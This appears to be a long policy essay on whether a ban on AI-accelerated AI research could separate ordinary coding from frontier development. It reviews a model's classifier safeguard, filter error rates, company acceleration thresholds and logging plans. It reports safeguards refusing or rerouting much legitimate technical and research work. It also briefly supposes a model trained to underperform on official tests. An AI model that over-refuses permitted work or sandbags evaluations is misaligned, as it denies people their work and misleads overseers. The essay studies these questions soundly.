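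Academic research is even harder to classify, because academics often study frontier models and publish results that anyone can use. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports fears that the restrictions would keep academics from testing Fable 5 or doing AI research in the public interest. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* was switched to Opus 4.8 after asking Fable 5 to check and repair possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine learning paper. The commenter doesn't say which classifier caused the switch. If it was the classifier for AI development, it treated a mathematics request as frontier work because the mathematics came from a machine learning paper.

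Anthropic had expected the first version not to affect the vast majority of coding work. In the revised card, it goes further and says the safeguard should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. This would reassure most researchers if accurate, but Anthropic published no measurements to support it.

### What the missing error rates leave open

Anthropic has apparently never published error rates for this safeguard, and the 0.03% estimate can't replace them. Suppose that users send ten million requests and the safeguard flags 3,000 of them, or 0.03%. The filter might be very good or very bad:

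| | Good filter | Bad filter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about frontier development | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 2,900 | 1,500 |
| Flagged by mistake | 100 | 1,500 |
| Missed | 100 | 8,500 |
| Total flagged | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The total alone is not enough to tell the good filter from the bad one. The good filter catches 97% of frontier development, and its flags are almost always correct. The bad one catches only 15%, and half of its flags are mistakes.

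Those mistakes would probably affect people whose work looks most like frontier development. If academic and safety researchers sent 10,000 of the ten million requests, and all 1,500 of the bad filter's mistakes were among those requests, the researchers would lose Fable 5's help on 15% of them.

High precision is difficult because frontier development is rare. If the good filter started flagging one in every thousand harmless requests, it would produce about 10,000 wrong flags alongside its 2,900 correct ones, so more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong. The visible version's loss of precision could therefore matter a great deal.

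Other published figures combine several safeguards, so they don't isolate the effect of the classifier for AI development. Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in one independent evaluation, mostly science questions, and refused about 35% of the tasks in another. In Anthropic's own run of Terminal-Bench, a test of ordinary coding and command-line work, 20.9% of attempts triggered a safety refusal. These figures show that Anthropic's safeguards as a group interrupted a lot of technical work, some of it presumably harmless.

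*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring risky work in areas such as virology. By Anthropic's own later standard, most of the requests it had been blocking were safe to allow. The classifier for AI development may have been better or worse than the first biology safeguard, and Anthropic has apparently announced no similar correction to it.

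Without error rates, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the safeguard stopped most frontier development or allowed most legitimate research, so the case doesn't show whether a classifier can reliably separate ordinary coding from AI development. Error rates alone would not show how much the safeguard slowed rival developers, because that also depends on how much worse they did with Opus 4.8.

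It is also unclear whether the safeguard still exists. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 names biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas and has no separate section on frontier LLM development. That is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the safeguard, since the launch post for Fable 5 didn't mention the safeguard either. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, restricts help with AI development.

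## Where a prohibition could draw its line instead

The Fable 5 safeguard separated coding from AI research by purpose instead of skill, and a government could try several other lines. Coding shades gradually into AI research, from repairing a web page to designing an optimizer, but the two can differ without a sharp boundary between them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, recursive self-improvement will probably arrive through many compounding improvements instead of one breakthrough, and there is no consensus on which signals should prompt action. Any line will therefore be somewhat arbitrary, but many laws work despite this. For example, nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult, so the law picks a birthday and accepts some odd results around it.

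The objection also needs a test for which improvements "produce" AI research ability. One test is whether improving something further makes AI research go faster. This is better than asking whether something contributes to AI research, which would cover electricity and spreadsheets, and nobody wants to ban either. It is also better than asking how much slower research would be without something, because research would stop without electricity. A better spreadsheet would make almost no difference to the speed of research, but better coding assistants do make a difference, so they remain a problem even under this stricter test.

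The objector can therefore accept vague borders and still have a good reply. The law can usually tolerate a vague border because conduct just inside it does little harm. A driver slightly under the speed limit is about as safe as one slightly over it, and the risks from a million such drivers don't combine into one enormous crash. But the effects of coding help do add up, and Kwa estimates that assistants that only write code, while people do everything else, let researchers get 2.83 times as much done. Each request might be harmless, but together they could produce the fast progress that the prohibition was supposed to prevent, even if the line between permitted and forbidden requests were perfectly clear.

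Four cases are useful for comparing the possible lines. In each of them an AI agent does the work:

1. It fixes a bug in a web shop.
2. It speeds up a general numerical library, which weather forecasters and engineers use as well as AI companies.
3. It repairs a training pipeline, the software that prepares data and runs training, at a frontier laboratory.
4. It chooses and runs a series of training experiments at the same laboratory.

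Supporters of narrow AI want to permit the web shop repair, and people who fear recursive self-improvement want to forbid the experiments. The library and the pipeline are harder because both are ordinary engineering that also speeds up AI research. Five possible lines would treat the cases like this:

| Line | Web shop | Numerical library | Training pipeline | Training experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
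| Ceiling on skill | Only with a weaker model | Only with a weaker model | Only with a weaker model | Only with a weaker model |
| Limit on machine learning knowledge | Full help | Nearly full help | Much of the help | Worse help |
| Purpose or user | Allowed | Allowed for general use | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Human direction | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if an engineer directs the repair | Forbidden if the agent chooses |
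| Effect on the pace of AI progress | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed until the pace reaches a limit | Allowed until the pace reaches a limit |

### A ceiling on coding and mathematical skill

A government could ban models that score above a certain level in coding and mathematics. It might use METR's time horizon and ban any model that completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. Outside evaluators could test public models without the developer's help, but they would need the developer to give them access to unreleased ones.

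The measurements are not precise enough to enforce a ceiling. METR's horizons could be wrong by a factor of more than two, so an evaluator couldn't tell which side of the ceiling a model was on. Tests also stop being informative when the best models solve nearly everything. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Under a legal ceiling, companies that now want high scores would want low ones, so a developer might train a model to do badly on the official test and well at everything else.

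Anthropic has already had trouble with a threshold based on ability. An earlier version of its safety policy set one at fully automating entry-level AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Coding is easier to test than research, so a ceiling on coding might work somewhat better, but only until models became too capable for the tests to measure.

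A ceiling could instead apply to general capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the first check would be of how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests but has not proposed a specific threshold. The other tests would matter a great deal, because perplexity is calculated from loss, and GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss despite very different abilities.

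The objection is to letting coding and mathematics improve, so it doesn't defeat a ceiling on skill, which would stop that improvement. But people who wanted to keep improving narrow AI would have to give that up. Neither the shop's owner nor the frontier laboratory would get better assistants. A ceiling at today's level would also leave the present acceleration in place, since Kwa's estimate concerns models that companies already use. To remove that acceleration, a government would have to take away assistants that people have now.

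### A limit on machine learning knowledge

A developer could instead train a model that programs very well but has little knowledge of machine learning, by leaving out papers on the subject, code for training models, and practice at running experiments. Inspectors could search the training data for such material and test the finished model on the subject, but only if the developer gave them access to the data.

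MLExpert's large improvement with practice at machine learning is some reason to think this would work. A model without such practice should be worse at choosing training experiments, but still excellent at fixing the web shop and almost as good at speeding up the numerical library, which mainly requires knowledge of chips and arithmetic.

The limit starts to fail in the training pipeline. When Claude found the debugging flag that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs, it tested one setting after another, as it might have with any large computer system. Much of the engineering in AI research is like this, so the composition claim still applies. The transfer claim could also weaken the limit. If agents learn to run good experiments partly by making ordinary software faster, removing machine learning from their training won't remove everything that makes them good at research.

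Users could also put the missing knowledge back. A laboratory could give an agent a folder of papers and working examples, or train the model further if its parameters were public, so the limit would hinder amateurs more than frontier laboratories.

The limit would also affect ordinary users, such as banks that train models to detect fraud and the developer of the travel app, who trained one to sort search results. Statistics and numerical optimization overlap heavily with machine learning, so an AI developer who removed too much would harm scientific programming too. The limit might delay automated research, particularly if nobody released a strong coding model that others could retrain, but given the objection, it would not be a lasting barrier.

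### The purpose or user of the work

A rule about purpose restricts what people do with a model's skills and leaves the skills themselves alone. Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts research activities in this way, and Anthropic's safeguard tried to recognise frontier development from users' requests. The company running a model is the obvious choice to check what it is used for, since it can see the requests. But a request to fix a data loader may look the same whether it comes from a travel company or a frontier laboratory.

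Checking who uses a coding agent may be easier. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that few companies can do it, and governments can identify most of them. A law could require those companies to keep strong coding agents out of their model development without restricting other customers. It would also have to cover the companies' own unreleased models, because these companies don't need to buy an assistant from anyone else.

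Enforcement would then depend on what happens inside a few companies, and some of them are already planning the necessary records. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out a plan to log all critical AI development activity and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and improper training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes closely monitoring the behaviour of models that the company's staff use. Neither company designed these measures to enforce a ban on AI research, but an inspector with access to such records could see which agents had worked on a training pipeline. The inspector would have to trust that the records were complete.

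This line permits the web shop repair and forbids both the pipeline repair and the experiments, which is close to what supporters of a prohibition want. The main gap is the library, because an agent could improve it for weather forecasters and a frontier laboratory could download the result the next day. One such improvement probably wouldn't matter much, since AlphaEvolve's faster code cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. But fifty reductions of 1% would cut training time by about 40%, and a rule about purpose would permit all of them if the agents were working on general software.

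The composition claim does not undermine this line, but transfer is a bigger problem because the prohibited ability stays in the model. Anyone who stole the model's parameters, or downloaded them after a developer published them, could use that ability for anything. The line is therefore workable for closed models at known companies, if inspectors can see inside those companies. Most web shop owners would hardly notice it, but it would affect academics and safety researchers considerably if regulators went by the content of requests, as they did with the Fable 5 safeguard.

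### How much people direct the work

A government could permit AI assistance in research as long as people remained in charge. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) make the most developed case for joint research between people and AI. The two researchers, who worked at Meta, want developers to build AI that works with human researchers at every stage, including choosing problems, creating benchmarks, designing experiments and analysing errors. They oppose the goal of AI that improves itself without people.

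Weston and Foerster make two arguments for having AI do research with people. First, people and AI are currently good at different things, so they should make discoveries faster together than AI could alone. Second, people who take part at each step can see what is happening and steer it, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified version of "solving AI". Weston and Foerster think that AI has become good at coding partly because developers worked hard on coding, and they want developers to put similar effort into research collaboration, with new benchmarks and training data.

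This would be a strange basis for a prohibition, because Weston and Foerster expect joint research to speed up AI progress and end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. Their proposal might make that outcome safer, but it would not prevent it. Training AI to help choose problems and design experiments would also directly improve its AI research ability. A company could train an AI to work with human researchers and later have it do the research without them.

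Whether human direction is a sensible place to draw the line depends on which danger a government most wants to prevent. If the main danger is that AI will pursue the wrong goals while nobody is watching, keeping people involved could help a great deal. But Scher and colleagues worry more about speed, and a laboratory whose staff approved every step could still build superhuman AI too soon.

Human direction is also a matter of degree. Anthropic reports that its agents have gone from editing files to running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. A regulator could measure how long agents work between human decisions, or what share of experiments a person chose. Company records could supply these figures, but they would not show how carefully people made each decision. Spending two minutes approving each of the 700 experiments in Karpathy's AutoResearch run would have taken about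 23 hours. That is a real burden, and although two or three employees could have shared it, they would still have had little time to think about each experiment.

Of the four cases, the rule would affect the training experiments most. The pipeline repair could go ahead if an engineer assigned the job and checked the fix, as happened at Anthropic. A rule that covered all software would force the shop's owner to supervise trivial repairs, so regulators would probably limit it to AI research. They would then have to decide what counts as AI research, which would again mean drawing a line by purpose.

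If the acceleration claim is right, requiring humans to direct the research would not limit its speed. Researchers could make all the important decisions themselves and still get Kwa's full uplift from faster coding.

### The effect on the pace of AI progress

A government could also limit how much AI speeds up companies' progress, however they use it, much as a cap limits a factory's total emissions. A laboratory could let agents repair its pipelines and choose its experiments until progress reached the limit, and would then have to cut back somewhere. The web shop would be unaffected unless the laboratory responded by withholding its best model from everyone. The numerical library would be harder to handle, because an improvement that anyone can download speeds up every laboratory, so a company could reach its limit partly because of work done by other people's agents.

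Anthropic's policy already contains a threshold of this kind, although it is voluntary. It covers AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research in important fields, and for now Anthropic assesses it only for AI research. The company would meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also meet it through a "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

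- Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at twice the old rate. The old rate means both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

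Engineering counts toward the threshold, so coding assistants could push Anthropic over it without choosing any experiments. The February version of the policy could have meant doubling either researcher productivity or the rate of AI progress, but Anthropic clarified in April that it meant AI progress, not researcher productivity. The difference is large, since Kwa's researcher uplift of 2.83 would make capabilities grow only about 1.4 times as fast.

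#### When Anthropic met its threshold

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read a private version, in which the central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

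Anthropic's public position then changed quickly while it was preparing to sell shares. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the successive versions of its stock market filing:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Anthropic's original filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had already missed one until afterwards, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
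| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | The models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold |

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible. The system card was about one model, while Anthropic based its November 10 decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The same amendment removed a sentence saying that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision.

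METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Its finding about the threshold was also more cautious than it may sound, since most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed it. Cotra was firmer about the autumn, and read METR's acceleration assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

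Cotra is probably right about October under the policy's wording, which requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. However, Anthropic must compare the new pace with its fastest sustained progress, and its models improved relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, so METR's comparison may have used too slow a baseline.

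The evidence can't settle the question for July, because reasonable changes to METR's later analysis moved its estimate by much more than the difference between 1.97 and 2. A law with a sharp limit at 2 would invite repeated disputes over measurements like these. A regulator could reduce the problem by acting at a lower figure, such as 1.5, but would then sometimes restrict companies whose progress had barely accelerated.

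Waiting for better measurements also has a drawback, because if the pace of progress has doubled, AI advances as much in six months as it used to in a year. Anthropic can avoid this delay because its threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. But expected acceleration is even harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or when it should arrive. The evidence that Anthropic had METR redact also included Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

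#### Who could check the pace

An outsider who sees only public models can miss some of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A regulator would therefore need access to each company's internal results, including the date staff began using each model.

METR had unusual access, but it did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The redactions in METR's assessment also meant that readers had to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which would let legislators check the reasoning even if the public couldn't.

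Working out how much of an acceleration was due to AI would be especially hard. When Claude Mythos brought a large jump in capability, Anthropic credited human work but would not share details, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. That explanation may well have been accurate, but under a prohibition, every company would have a strong reason to credit its staff and chips instead of its AI.

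Staff surveys are a poor substitute. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a survey of model use provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A threshold that applied only once AI had completely replaced researchers would have the same flaw.

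Outside assessors are gaining more access to OpenAI. On November 16, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess it from the inside. The arrangement includes a secure place to work on site, discussions with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Its stated subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring. A regulator who wanted to limit the pace of research would have to add that pace to the subjects assessed and make access compulsory.

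#### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A single law would also have to choose among quite different definitions of dangerous acceleration. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, High, if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the upper level, Critical, if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep doing so for several months.

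The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when developers have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. A model reaches the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

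| Company | Threshold based on acceleration | Threshold based on replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Twice the old rate of progress, with AI plausibly a substantial cause | All the company's research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Five times the 2024 rate, for several months | A superhuman research scientist |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Substantially faster than historical rates | Any Google team working to improve AI |

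A company whose progress had doubled because of AI would meet Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's. It would be far below OpenAI's Critical level but might well have reached the High level. Giving a researcher one good engineer would at most roughly double the researcher's output, and Kwa's estimate for Anthropic's staff is already higher than that. OpenAI's High level is therefore closer to measuring researcher uplift, which coding assistants can provide by themselves.

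These definitions may change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising its framework in August, after a model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

#### What happens after a company crosses the line

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more a warning than a prohibition, because the company may choose to pause after crossing it but does not have to. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explains that the company's earlier policy required it to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because it did not want to stop while competitors continued. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes what replaced the pledge for automated research as a commitment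 to pursue goals in a public safety roadmap, including ambitious security projects, detailed logs of AI development and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour.

The objection does not rule out a limit on the pace of progress, because such a limit counts acceleration from every source, including coding. The practical difficulties are measuring the pace quickly enough and making companies slow down. A government could require a company that exceeded the limit to use fewer agents, but the company might get the same acceleration from better ones. Cutting the company's computing power for training and experiments would be easier to verify, and nobody would have to decide whether an agent was coding or doing research.
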